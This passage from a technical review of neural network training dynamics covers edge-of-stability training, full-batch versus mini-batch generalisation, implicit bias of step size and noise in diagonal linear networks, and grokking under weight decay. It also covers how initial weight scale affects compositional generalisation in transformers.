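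The oscillations grew until the loss jumped, but training did not diverge. The sharpness stayed at or just above 200 for the rest of the run, while the loss fluctuated over short periods but fell over long ones. Cohen and colleagues call this regime the edge of stability. When they cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 during a run, the sharpness, which the higher rate had been holding down, immediately started to rise again and stopped near 300.

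Choosing a learning rate small enough to avoid this regime can make training much slower. On the small network with cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for classification, training took 3,700 steps at a stable rate and 1,000 at a larger one. For a VGG image classifier trained by gradient flow, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Gradient descent would need a rate below 0.0009 to keep the sharpness under the limit throughout.

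Sharpness rose less in wider and shallower networks and on easy tasks, so small recovery experiments may never reach the edge of stability. How far the final sharpness falls below 2/η also depends on the model. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that deep networks end with a sharpness just below 2/η, while matrix factorisation often ends well below it, as the run from (10, 0) did.

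### Full-batch training on CIFAR-10

These instabilities are one reason why full-batch training had a poor reputation. The other was the belief that networks need the noise of mini-batches to generalise. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization*, tested that belief with a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They started from a mini-batch recipe and changed it in stages:

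| Training procedure | Weight updates | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mini-batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, otherwise the same recipe | 300 | 75.42% |
| Longer training and a gentler learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Gradient clipping added | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Gradient penalty added, learning rate doubled | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| Penalty computed on blocks of 32 images | 3,000 | 95.68% |

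The first full-batch run made as many passes over the data as the mini-batch run but only 300 updates, so much of its 20-point deficit came from a failure to optimise. Clipping, which shortens any gradient longer than 0.25, limited the damage from sudden jumps in the loss. With clipping, the full-batch run reached a training loss similar to the mini-batch run's, but it still got about 6% of the validation images wrong, compared with about 4% for mini-batch training.

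The penalty closed that remaining gap. It adds to the loss

(η/4) × the average, over fixed blocks of images, of the squared length of each block's gradient

Earlier theory showed that mini-batch training approximately minimises the loss plus this term. Geiping and colleagues added the term explicitly, using fixed blocks. Adding it to mini-batch training did not help significantly, which suggests that the term replaces something mini-batches already provide.

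These runs still used random flips and crops of the images. To remove that source of randomness too, Geiping and colleagues prepared ten altered copies of every image in advance. Full-batch training on this fixed set reached 95.11%, and mini-batch training reached 95.20%. With no altered images, the full-batch recipe reached 89.17%, while mini-batch training reached 84.32% with its usual settings and 90.07% after retuning.

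So the network can generalise without random gradients, but plain full-batch descent did not match mini-batch training. To match it, full-batch descent needed a penalty that imitates the effect of mini-batches, extra gradient calculations for that penalty, and ten times as many passes over the data. Adding simple random noise to the full-batch gradient instead did not work, giving 61% with one kind of noise and 79% with another. All these networks started from weights of ordinary size, so the study gives no evidence about tiny initial weights.

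### What the oscillations do

Later theory explains why full-batch training survives at the edge of stability. Suppose that the weights oscillate around a point w along the steepest direction, with displacement x. Expanding the gradient at the displaced point gives three terms:

gradient at w + x × sharpness × (steepest direction) + ½x² × (gradient of the sharpness)

The second term drives the oscillation and averages to zero over time, because x is positive as often as it is negative. The third term does not average to zero, because x² is always positive. On average, the oscillation therefore has the same effect as gradient descent on the sharpness, and a larger oscillation strengthens this effect. Once the sharpness falls below 2/η, the oscillation shrinks and the effect weakens.

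In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) turned this into a prediction of the whole path. They replace x² with its running average and choose that average so that the sharpness stays exactly at 2/η instead of rising. The resulting smooth curve, the central flow, follows gradient flow while the sharpness is below 2/η and, once the sharpness reaches 2/η, removes the part of each step that would raise it further.

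They tested it on a vision transformer trained on part of CIFAR-10 at a learning rate of 0.01. The sharpness reached 200 after about 2,900 steps. After that, gradient descent moved steadily away from gradient flow but stayed close to the central flow. The derivation is informal, and its support comes from similar numerical agreement across several architectures.

One can test whether a theorem about gradient flow applies to a real full-batch run by checking whether the sharpness stays below 2/η. In these experiments, gradient flow was a good approximation while it did and a poor one afterwards. A low final loss does not show whether the approximation held.

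### Large steps in the squared-weight model

For the model βᵢ = pᵢ² − mᵢ², the effect of the learning rate on the learned function can be calculated. Take again the single example with input (1, 2) and label 1, which gradient flow from tiny weights fits with coefficients close to (0, 0.5). For small initial weights and nonnegative coefficients, the sharpness of an exact fit is about

4(β₁ + 4β₂)

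This is 8 at (0, 0.5), 7.2 at the l2 solution (0.2, 0.4) and 4 at (1, 0). The sparse solution that small weights favour is the sharpest of the three, and it tolerates rates only up to 0.25. Running gradient descent from α = 0.01 gives:

| Learning rate | Final β₁ |
|---|---|
| Gradient flow | 0.0070 |
| 0.01 | 0.0073 |
| 0.1 | 0.0097 |
| 0.2 | 0.0125 |
| 0.26 | At least 0.077, if it converges |

The first four rows show a mild effect unrelated to instability. A finite step multiplies p₁ by 1 + 2ηe and p₂ by 1 + 4ηe, where η is the learning rate and e is the error. With η = 0.1 and e = 1, these factors are 1.2 and 1.4. In gradient flow, p₂ grows at exactly twice the percentage rate of p₁, so it would grow by a factor of 1.2² = 1.44 while p₁ grew by 1.2. The finite step therefore reduces the faster coefficient's advantage, and the slower one ends up larger than it would in gradient flow.

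The last row differs from the others because at a learning rate of 0.26 the stability limit is 7.7, and no exact fit with β₁ below 0.077 satisfies it. β₂ oscillates around 0.5 while p₁ grows slowly, until the solution is flat enough for the oscillation to stop.

Even, Pesme and colleagues (2023), in *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks*, derived the general rule. One step multiplies pᵢ by 1 + 2ηgᵢ and mᵢ by 1 − 2ηgᵢ, where gᵢ is the downhill slope of the loss for coefficient i. The product pᵢmᵢ, which gradient flow keeps at α², therefore changes by a factor of 1 − 4η²gᵢ². Let Gᵢ be the total reduction in ln(pᵢmᵢ) over the run, which is roughly 4η² times the sum of gᵢ² over all steps. They call these numbers the gain. Apart from a small correction, training ends at the exact fit with the smallest penalty Q_α, but with an effective starting size for each coefficient:

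αᵢ² = α² e^(−Gᵢ)

For small weights, the penalty per unit of coefficient i is then proportional to ln(1/α²) + Gᵢ. If all the gains are equal, large steps act like a smaller α and bring the solution closer to the minimum l1 norm. If the gains are unequal, the coefficients with the largest gains are penalized most, and training may miss the sparse solution even though every effective starting size has shrunk.

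### Why noise can help where large steps hurt

Even and colleagues compared full-batch gradient descent with training on one random example at a time. They used 20 examples with 30 inputs each, of which 3 mattered, and started from α = 0.1. At small learning rates, the two methods gave nearly the same result. As the learning rate increased, the test loss fell for training on one example at a time and rose for full-batch training.

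The squared slopes at the start of training explain the difference. Suppose that the inputs are independent standard normal variables and the three nonzero coefficients all equal 1. The full-batch slope for each coefficient is close to that coefficient's target value. The mean square of this slope is 1.2 for a coefficient that belongs in the solution and 0.15 for one that does not, a ratio of 8. With one example at a time, the slopes for all coefficients are noisy, and the mean squares are 5 and 3, a ratio of 1.7. Full-batch steps therefore mainly increase the penalty on the coefficients that the model should learn, while single-example steps increase the penalty on all coefficients by similar amounts.

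The argument assumes that the early steps determine the pattern of the gains. Even and colleagues observed this in their runs but could not prove it for the whole path. The pattern becomes more extreme near the largest learning rate that still converges. Close to the sparse solution, the weights behind the unwanted coefficients are almost zero, so only the wanted coefficients can oscillate. In full-batch training the wanted coefficients drifted towards zero, whereas in single-example training all the coefficients fluctuated and the solution became sparser.

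Noise also increases the total gain. For normally distributed inputs, the expected total is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. Training on single examples therefore has about n times the total gain of training on the full batch of n examples at the same learning rate.

*Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion, 2021) had already analysed the benefit of noise, using a continuous approximation to single-example training. The paper found that noise shrinks the effective α by a factor that depends exponentially on the learning rate times the total loss accumulated during training, so slower training leads to a sparser solution. The experiments used 40 examples, 100 inputs and 5 nonzero coefficients, and the largest learning rate that still converged. Single-example training reached a lower test loss than full-batch training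 at every starting scale shown, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

To test the explanation directly, they ran single-example descent from α = 0.01, computed the run's effective starting weights, and ran full-batch descent from those. The full-batch run converged to nearly the same solution. In this model, then, full-batch descent can recover the benefit of noise by starting from smaller weights. However, each full-batch step takes n times as much computation as a single-example step, and finding the right starting size requires doing a noisy run first.

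The noisy solution generalises better for the sparse targets that Pesme and colleagues study, although they describe it as always doing so. A smaller effective α worsens generalisation when the target has many nonzero coefficients, just as a smaller actual α does. Pesme and colleagues expect no benefit from the noise in the kernel regime, where the loss falls too quickly for the effect of the noise to build up.

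### When large full-batch steps help

Full-batch descent with large steps doesn't always harm sparse recovery. *Implicit Bias of the Step Size in Linear Diagonal Neural Networks* (2022) shows that when the inputs' averages are not zero, large steps can move training out of the kernel regime, while gradient flow from the same start stays in it.

The stability limit explains how. Let μᵢ be the average of input i, and take the loss to be half the mean squared error. At an exact fit, the sharpness is at least 4 Σᵢ μᵢ²(pᵢ² + mᵢ²), and pᵢ² + mᵢ² is never smaller than |βᵢ|. A solution that is stable at rate η must therefore satisfy

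Σᵢ μᵢ²|βᵢ| ≤ 1/(2η)

This limits a weighted l1 norm. If every input has an average of 1, a learning rate of 0.1 excludes all solutions with an l1 norm above 5. Large initial weights would otherwise lead to the l2 solution, which may have a much larger l1 norm. In this case, a higher learning rate therefore favors sparser solutions.

With centred inputs, the averages are zero and the bound disappears. If the inputs are independent with variance 1 and there are many examples, the sharpness is close to four times the largest pᵢ² + mᵢ². A solution with one coefficient of 1 then has a sharpness of about 4, while one with ten coefficients of 0.1 has a sharpness of about 0.4, although their l1 norms are equal, so large steps favour the spread-out solution. With fewer examples than inputs, the calculation is only a rough guide, but its conclusion agrees with the experiments by Even and colleagues,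 which used centred inputs. Subtracting the average from each input before training could therefore reverse the effect of a large learning rate.

### Is gradient descent needed at all?

All these effects depend on the path of training selecting the solution. The alternative, already raised for matrices, is that most weight settings that fit the data also generalise well, so any reasonable method would find a good one. This is the volume hypothesis. Researchers test it by drawing weights at random, a method they call "guess and check".

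Alexander and colleagues explain, with proofs, why random draws fail in wide matrix products but succeed in very deep ones. In a product of wide random matrices, each entry is a sum of many random terms. In the limit of infinite width the entries become independent, so seeing some of them gives no information about the rest. If the observed entries of a 2-by-2 matrix are 4, 2 and 2, the rank-1 completion has 1 as the last entry, but guess and check with very wide factors would put a random number centred on zero there. For normally distributed weights and width k, the advantage over a single blind draw is at most of order 1/√k.

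Depth has the opposite effect. A product of many random square matrices stretches one direction far more than the others, so after rescaling it is almost a rank-1 matrix. If the target also has rank 1 and the measurements preserve the size of low-rank matrices, almost any random draw that fits the measurements is close to the target. The chance that such a draw is far from the target is of order 1/depth.

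The experiments, which used 15 measurements of a 5-by-5 matrix of rank 1, showed both effects. The depth theorem covers only rank-1 targets, which are also what deep random products tend to produce, so it doesn't show that random draws would recover a matrix of higher rank. The width theorem assumes that how closely a draw must fit the data stays fixed as the width grows, and a much stricter requirement might change the result.

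For neural networks, how guess and check compares with gradient training seems to depend on the amount of data. One earlier experiment found that guess and check generalised worse, but it used at most 32 examples. Another, with far more data, found that typical weights that fit the data did about as well as trained ones. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) examined dataset sizes between these two, using image classifiers whose weights could only be +1 or −1.

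Drawing weights at random would have taken far too long, so the study used the Wang–Landau algorithm to estimate how many weight settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. The algorithm is a random walk through the weights that becomes less likely to return to a combination the more often it has visited it. This evens out the visits, and the correction needed to do so gives the counts. The experiments covered three architectures with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, two image datasets, and 30, 300 or 600 training examples. The advantage of gradient training over random draws generally shrank as the number of examples grew.

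Two studies of ordinary trained networks measured volumes more directly. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) finds that solutions that fit the training data but generalise poorly occupy much smaller regions of weight space than solutions that generalise well. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) also estimates smaller volumes for networks that overfit. It describes its results as broadly consistent with the hypothesis but does not claim that they confirm it.

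Recovery experiments use as few examples as possible. According to evidence from Pakman and colleagues, the training procedure matters most when examples are scarce, and random draws are then the poorest substitute for it. With plenty of data, good generalisation is much weaker evidence about the initial weights or the learning rate.

### Full-batch training in a recovery experiment

Full-batch runs are reproducible, so any difference between two runs on the same data at the same learning rate must come from the starting weights. Success or failure in the experiments on two tanh neurons could therefore be traced to a single ratio between the initial weights. With random batches, the order of the examples would have been a second possible cause.

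Full-batch training also follows the theorems more closely, provided the steps are small enough. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut showed that, for diagonal networks of any depth, gradient descent ends where gradient flow would have ended from a slightly different starting point. Their bound on the difference between the two starting points is proportional to the largest step size. Earlier arguments that compared the two paths step by step required exponentially small steps or allowed exponentially large errors. In the table for the input (1, 2), the deviation in β₁ is also roughly proportional to the learning rate when the rate is small, growing about nine times larger as the rate rises from 0.01 to 0.1.

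The tanh experiments that recovered a function from about 21 examples used tuned learning rates between 0.05 and 0.5. A rate of 0.05 limits the sharpness of the final solution to 40, and a rate of 0.5 limits it to 4, so tuning could have excluded some exact fits as well as changing the training speed. An experimenter can check this by recording the sharpness during training, or by repeating the run with half the learning rate and twice as many steps. If the learned function changes in the repeated run, the learning rate partly explains the recovery.

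We can't infer from these full-batch results how many examples mini-batch training would need. In the squared-weight model, noise can make a given starting scale behave like a smaller one, so a full-batch run may fail to recover a sparse target that a noisy run from the same weights would find. On a dense target, the noise could do harm. Some conclusions carry over to mini-batch training. For example, ReLU neurons still align on a linear target when training uses one example at a time. But there is no general correction for the noise. Under mini-batch training, the sharpness doesn't settle at 2/η or any other fixed value, and Cohen and colleagues leave open the question of a central flow for that case.

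A full-batch failure is just as hard to interpret on larger problems. The ResNet-18 that reached 75% and the one that reached almost 96% were trained on the same images, both without mini-batches.

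## Large initial weights with weight decay: reaching a simple solution late

Large initial weights can also lead to a simple solution if they are slowly shrunk during training. The usual way to do this is weight decay, which adds λ/2 times the sum of squared weights to the loss. Each step then also multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ. A network trained this way often fits its training examples early but predicts new ones well only much later. This is called delayed generalisation, or grokking, and researchers first noticed it in networks learning arithmetic.

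### Larger starts, longer delays

*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) produced the delay on purpose by enlarging the standard initial weights. In one test, a tanh student network with two hidden layers learned from 100 examples labelled by a teacher network of the same shape. Students that started at half the standard scale generalised quickly with or without weight decay. Students that started at twice the standard scale never generalised without weight decay, generalised late with a little, and generalised sooner with more. The time to generalise was proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the strength of the weight decay, but the time to fit the training set did not depend on λ.

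The same treatment delayed generalisation on 1,000 MNIST digits, on film reviews and on molecules. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) used plain full-batch gradient descent on two further tasks. The first was addition modulo 97, with a two-layer ReLU network trained on 40% of all pairs of numbers. The second was completing a 97-by-97 multiplication table, a rank-1 matrix, from 5% of its entries.

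| Task | Initial scale | λ | Steps to fit the training set | Steps to generalise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (Liu and colleagues) | 6 times standard | 1 | Under 100 | From about 1,000 |
| Modular addition (Lyu and colleagues) | Standard | 10^−4 | 10^6 | About 10^7 |
| Multiplication table (Lyu and colleagues) | 10 times the identity matrix | 10^−4 | About 10 | About 10^6 |

In modular addition, raising the scale from 1 to 100 times the standard one delayed the jump in test accuracy further.

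### Why the delay ends

Liu and colleagues suggested that good solutions lie near a particular weight norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights). Weights that start large have to shrink to that norm, which takes time proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the weight decay strength. Lyu and colleagues object that the norm alone cannot explain the delay in a ReLU classifier without biases, because multiplying all its weights by a positive constant leaves its decisions unchanged.

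They explain the delay by the kernel regime instead. A large start leads to the kernel solution first. For a long time after that, decay mainly rescales the weights, and they stay close to αe^(−λt) times the fixed starting direction. The kernel regime ends when that factor falls to ordinary size, at about

t = ln(α)/λ

Lyu and colleagues prove that this transition is sharp as α grows. For any constant c between 0 and 1, the network still computes the kernel solution at time (1 − c)ln(α)/λ. By (1 + c)ln(α)/λ, it is close to a point that meets the first-order conditions for the smallest-norm fit (or, in classification, the largest margin). The theorem doesn't guarantee that this point is the global optimum. It assumes an initial output of zero and a smooth model whose output scales as a power of its weights, which excludes ReLU.

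In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025) prove a related result for general losses. In the limit of small weight decay λ, training first follows the path it would take without decay. Then, at times of order 1/λ, it drifts along the set of solutions it has reached, reducing the weight norm.

The squared-weight model βᵢ = pᵢ² − mᵢ² makes the transition easy to calculate. With weight decay, gradient flow becomes

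dpᵢ/dt = 2gᵢpᵢ − λpᵢ and dmᵢ/dt = −2gᵢmᵢ − λmᵢ

The data terms cancel in the product pᵢmᵢ, so it equals α²e^(−2λt). The rest of the earlier derivation still holds, so at each time t the coefficients minimise the penalty Q for a starting scale of αe^(−λt), among all coefficients that give the same training outputs. In effect, weight decay moves the model from the large-start solution to the small-start solution during a single run.

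We reuse the earlier example with input (1, 2) and label 1, setting α = 10 and λ = 0.001. For the last column, we assume that the target is (0, 0.5) and the test inputs are independent standard normal variables.

| Time | Effective scale | β₁ | β₂ | Mean squared test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 10 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.05 |
| 2,300 | 1 | 0.199 | 0.400 | 0.05 |
| 4,600 | 0.1 | 0.067 | 0.467 | 0.006 |
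| 6,900 | 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.496 | 0.00006 |

The model fits its example almost immediately, but the test error barely moves for the next 2,300 units of time. If the target were (0.2, 0.4) instead, the same run would be right at first and wrong by the end. Lyu and colleagues observed this reversal, which they call misgrokking, in a classification task with 32 examples, where test accuracy reached 100% early and later fell to nearly 50%.

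### Whether weight decay is necessary

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, obtained the delay in generalisation with plain gradient descent and no weight decay, while the weight norm rose. Their main example was a two-layer network learning a quadratic function of D inputs. The network's initial features favour linear functions, so the kernel solution needs on the order of D² examples, while a network that learns features can learn the function from far fewer. With 50 examples the network never generalised, with 120 it generalised late, and with 500 the training and test losses fell together.

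They controlled the delay by multiplying the network's output by a factor. For a two-layer network with initial scale σ, the product of this factor and σ² determined how far training stayed in the kernel regime. On MNIST, reducing the factor removed the delay that Liu and colleagues had created, without changing the initial weights. This is strong evidence that a large initial norm matters because it produces the kernel regime. Weight decay can help a network leave that regime. In a small transformer learning modular addition, raising the decay from 1 to 5 removed the delay, and raising the output factor from 0.5 to 1.4 brought it back.

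These results are compatible with the failures at zero decay. Without decay, gradient flow on squared loss stops once the network fits the training data exactly, so features can keep changing only while some training error remains. Kumar and colleagues studied networks that were not completely lazy and began to learn useful features before that error was gone. In the limit of a very large output factor, these networks also kept the poor kernel solution. Liu and colleagues also used no decay in their molecule experiment, but the test loss still dropped sharply at about 10,000 steps when the weights started at three times the standard scale.

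With a classification loss, the weights keep moving even without weight decay. Lyu and colleagues trained on modular addition without decay and saw test accuracy rise to 100%, but only between about 10^100 and 10^10,000 units of time. They could simulate training for that long only by dividing the learning rate by the loss. Weight decay is therefore not strictly necessary, but it can make the wait practical, though still long.

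The exact role of the weight norm is still disputed. *Deep Grokking* (2024) reports almost identical norm curves for two networks that generalised very differently because their training sets differed in size. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) calls the causal link unclear.

Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested the link directly in modular addition. They rescaled the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple ρ of the value at which an unconstrained run generalised. For ρ between 0.85 and 1.15, the network generalised at every norm, after a time proportional to about e^(7.5ρ), so a norm 10% higher roughly doubled the time. They conclude that apparent failures at higher norms are runs that stopped too soon. But layer normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals,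 altered the effect, and the delay above the usual norm did not fully carry over to a second task.

### Condensation in a ReLU network with weight decay

The theorem by Lyu's group leaves out ReLU networks and does not describe individual neurons. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, follow the neurons of a two-layer ReLU network with one input. A neuron has an output weight a, and its input weight and bias form a vector of length r at angle θ. The loss is the mean squared error plus the decay term. Gradient flow gives

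da/dt = −2rq − λa

dr/dt = −2aq − λr

dθ/dt = −2(a/r)p

Here q is the average, over the examples, of the network's error (its output minus the label) times the output of a neuron of length 1 at angle θ, and p is the derivative of q with respect to θ. A negative q means the network's output is too low, on average, where this neuron is active, so fitting the data makes a neuron with positive a grow.

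The imbalance between the layers, which stays constant without decay, now shrinks:

a² − r² = e^(−2λt) × (its initial value)

The layers therefore become balanced, however they start.

The decay rate λ doesn't appear in the angle equation, so decay can turn a neuron only indirectly, by keeping some training error alive. After the fast initial fit, the vector of errors settles near

−λ(K + λI)^(−1) y

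where y is the vector of labels, I is the identity matrix and K is the tangent kernel on the training examples, divided by their number. Large weights make K large and the errors tiny. As decay shrinks the weights, K falls roughly as e^(−2λt), so the errors grow as e^(2λt), and with them the force that turns the neurons. In a one-example version with λ = 0.001, the error is 0.01% of the label when K = 10 and 1% when K = 0.1.

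The surviving neurons eventually stop shrinking. A balanced neuron with positive a has a steady amplitude |a|r when q = −λ/2, because the pull of the data then cancels the weight decay. Near a minimum where q has this value, the gap between the neuron's angle and the minimum closes at a rate of about λ. Condensation therefore takes a time of order 1/λ and is slow for the same reason as shrinking.

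In the main experiment, the target was

0.2 max(0, x − 1/3) + 0.2 max(0, −x − 1/3)

and the training inputs were −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1. Xu and colleagues trained 200 neurons for 80,000 full-batch steps, with a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 0.001. All weights started with a standard deviation of 200^−0.4, or about 0.12. Each epoch was one step.

| Epoch | State of the network | Imbalance left, by the formula |
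|---|---|---|
| 447 | Training loss at its minimum, neuron directions widely scattered | 91% |
| 16,000 | Amplitudes nearly steady, directions narrower but still dispersed | 4% |
| 80,000 | Neurons in tight groups, function close to the target | 0.00001% |

If the angles within a group shrink exponentially at rate λ, they should become about 600 times smaller between the last two rows. Xu and colleagues did observe a roughly exponential decrease. The test error also fell late in training. Neurons that responded to no training example kept their directions while their amplitudes decayed towards zero.

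The equations above are exact, but the theorems about the three stages need further assumptions. The proof for the fast fit takes the width to infinity. The proof for the shrinking stage covers only its early part, and assumes that no neuron changes which examples activate it, that the ratio of a to r stays bounded, and that p and q are small compared with λ. The proof for condensation assumes exactly balanced neurons that already lie near a minimum of q, and that this minimum stays deep enough and moves slowly. Xu and colleagues drew these conditions partly from their experiments, where amplitudes settled before the groups tightened. They did not prove that a run from large random weights always reaches these conditions.

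Condensation also doesn't guarantee that the network recovers the target. When the targets had three kinks, the trained networks had more directions than the target. Weight decay shifts the solution too. For the four training points above, the symmetric pair of neurons that minimises the loss with λ = 0.001 has slopes of about 0.190 instead of 0.2 and kinks at about ±0.313 instead of ±0.333. The pair approaches the target only as λ goes to zero, and the network takes longer to reach a simple solution when λ is smaller.

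### The cost of each route

Small initial weights take time to grow away from zero, at a rate set by the data, while large ones with weight decay take time to shrink, at a rate set by λ. In the squared-weight example, training from α = 0.01 without decay brings the output within 1% of the label in about 1.6 units of time and ends with β₁ = 0.007. Starting from α = 10 with λ = 0.001, β₁ takes 6,900 units to fall that low. Raising λ to 0.1 would cut this to 69 units but leave the final output 2.5% below the label.

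The gap in steps is even wider. At α = 10 the sharpness is 4,000, so training is stable at the start only if the learning rate is below 0.0005. If the rate stays fixed, the run takes about 14 million steps, compared with fewer than 20 for the small start at a rate of 0.1. Raising the learning rate as the weights shrink would save many of those steps.

Xu and colleagues compared a small start without decay to a large start with decay on their four points. The small start, with a standard deviation of 0.005, also produced two dominant groups of neurons. It fitted the data more slowly than the large start with decay, which reached a low training loss within a few hundred steps but condensed much later. Without decay, the large start never condensed. The large start therefore saved time only in reaching a low training loss.

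Depth could change this comparison. In networks with three or more layers, the time training spends near zero after a small initialization grows as a power of 1/α, while the transition from a large initialization still happens at about ln(α)/λ. But the sharpness at a large initialization grows as α^(2(L−1)) for L layers, which requires a much smaller learning rate at first.

Combining small initial weights with weight decay can fail. In a chain of three equal weights of size u, fitting the data makes each weight grow at a relative rate of about u, while decay shrinks it at rate λ. Weights that start at 10^−4 with λ = 0.001 therefore collapse to zero.

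### Recovery experiments with one training length

An experiment that compares initial scales at a single training length may measure how quickly each network learns instead of the solution it eventually reaches. Someone who stopped the four-point run at epoch 447 would have found a scattered network with a poor test error, and might have concluded that large initial weights cannot lead to a simple function.

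Stopping at a fixed training error doesn't solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues stopped their toy and matrix runs at an error of 10^−9. In the squared-weight example with α = 10, the squared error falls below that threshold after 0.003 units of time, when the model still has the l2 solution. Weight decay later shrinks the weights and pushes the error back above the threshold.

A failed run from large weights is therefore hard to interpret without the value of λ and the test error over time. With squared loss, no decay and an exact fit, more steps will not help. With decay, the run should last well beyond ln(α)/(ηλ) steps. For modular addition with the settings that Lyu and colleagues used, raising the initial scale from 1 to 100 times the standard one adds about 23 million steps to this estimate. A successful early result needs the same check, because longer training can undo it when the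 target suits the kernel solution.

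## Transformers and language models: does a smaller start help at scale?

Language models use transformers, networks that read a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words or numbers) and predict the next one. Attention layers bring information from earlier positions to each position, and feed-forward layers then process it. Researchers train transformers on mini-batches, usually with Adam or its variant AdamW, which divide each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's usual size.

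That division changes how long weights stay near zero. Under Adam, a weight whose gradient keeps the same sign moves by about the learning rate at every step, almost regardless of how small the gradient is. At a learning rate of 2 × 10^−4, a weight of 5 × 10^−4 can double in three steps, while a weight of 0.022 needs about 110. The waiting times calculated for gradient flow therefore don't apply to these experiments.

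### Applying a rule or copying an answer

*Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions* uses a small arithmetic task. Each input has nine tokens, including a number from 20 to 99 followed by two instructions. Instruction 1 means add 5, 2 means add 1, 3 means subtract 2 and 4 means subtract 8. The other six tokens are distractors. For example, 23 followed by instructions 1 and 2 should give 29.

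Fourteen of the 16 ordered pairs of instructions had correct labels in training. The pair (3, 4) should subtract 10, but its training labels subtracted 6. The pair (4, 3) never appeared. A network that had learned the four instructions would subtract 10 for (4, 3), while one that treated it the same as (3, 4) would subtract 6.

The starting weights had standard deviation d^−γ, where d is the number of inputs to a layer. At the main width of 400, the standard deviation is 0.17 for γ = 0.3, 0.05 for the usual γ = 0.5 and 0.008 for γ = 0.8. Networks with large starting weights subtracted 6, with nearly 100% accuracy over part of the range, while those with small starting weights tended to subtract 10. Deep networks with the largest weights did poorly even on pairs from the training set. GPT-2, an early language-model design from OpenAI, showed the same shift on this task.

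The two-layer networks reached the two answers through different computations. The copying network first merged the two instructions, ignoring their order, and then brought in the number. The other network applied the number to each instruction separately and then combined the results. This second method needs only four rules, while the first, which treats mirror-image pairs as identical, needs ten.

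For each random seed, the experimenters tried nine learning rates and kept the best score for each of the two answers, then averaged over three seeds. The results therefore show which answer a network can reach at some learning rate, and are weaker evidence of what a single run will do. The false label for (3, 4) could also have affected the outcome, but Xu and colleagues describe a similar progression when neither (3, 4) nor (4, 3) appears in training. As the starting weights shrink, the networks first memorise single examples, then handle familiar pairs, then give both missing pairs the same answer, and finally apply all four instructions correctly.

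On more realistic tasks, the first paper changed the starting scale and the weight decay together. COGS, one of these tasks, tests whether a network can interpret sentences with unfamiliar structures. With 20,000 training examples, both configurations scored over 99% on familiar structures, but the one with small initial weights and strong decay did better on new ones. *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2025), an extended study, also credits the two settings jointly. These comparisons can't separate the effect of the starting scale from that of weight decay.

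### Which tokens separate first

Yao, Zhang and Xu (2025), in *An Analysis for Reasoning Bias of Language Models with Small Initialization*, combined a rule-based task and a memory task in one training set. Each sequence contained a number from 21 to 120 followed by two smaller numbers that served as instructions. If the instructions were from 11 to 20, the label was the sum of all three numbers. If they were from 1 to 10, the label was random but fixed for each combination, so the network could only memorise it. The instruction pairs (11, 13) and (13, 11) appeared only in the test set.

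At γ = 0.3, a two-layer transformer learned the sums and the random labels at about the same speed, and its loss on the held-out pairs hardly changed. At γ = 0.8, it learned the sums much faster than the random labels, and its loss on the held-out pairs fell too.

The explanation resembles early alignment in ReLU networks. A transformer stores a vector of weights for each token, called its embedding. While all the weights are tiny, the network gives every possible label almost the same probability. The direction in which a token's embedding first moves then depends only on

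(distribution of labels in sequences containing the token) − (uniform distribution)

Sequences with instruction 11 have an average label of about 97, and those with instruction 20 about 106. The embeddings of the adding instructions therefore move apart in numerical order. The memory instructions all have the same distribution of labels, so training changes their embeddings in the same way and they stay nearly identical. While they do, the network can't memorise separate answers for these instructions.

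This mechanism depends on label statistics, and a task can have helpful statistics without involving reasoning. Yao and colleagues tested a second random task in which the range of possible labels depended on the number and the instructions. It still required memorisation, but the network learned it much faster than the first.

They also trained GPT-2 on a mixture of logic puzzles and simple children's stories. The loss on the puzzles fell faster, and early in training the embeddings of puzzle tokens were more distinct, with an average cosine similarity of 0.123, compared with 0.531 for story tokens. But the puzzles are synthetic, so their repetitive wording could also explain why the network learned them sooner.

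### A task where small weights did worse

Ali (2026), in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, found the opposite effect of scale on a similar task. Each of eight instructions applied its own random permutation to 16 symbols. Two-layer transformers of width 64 trained on 45 of the 64 ordered pairs of instructions and were tested on the other 19. The table shows the results of 12 seeds at each scale, with weight decay on for a quarter of the run.

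| Starting weights relative to standard | Seeds above 50% on new pairs | Average accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 of 12 | 64% |
| 0.7 | 12 of 12 | 85% |
| 1.1 | 12 of 12 | 97% |

At this width, half the standard size corresponds to γ = 0.67, which would count as small in the other papers. A small start made success less reliable, though some runs that started small still reached almost perfect accuracy.

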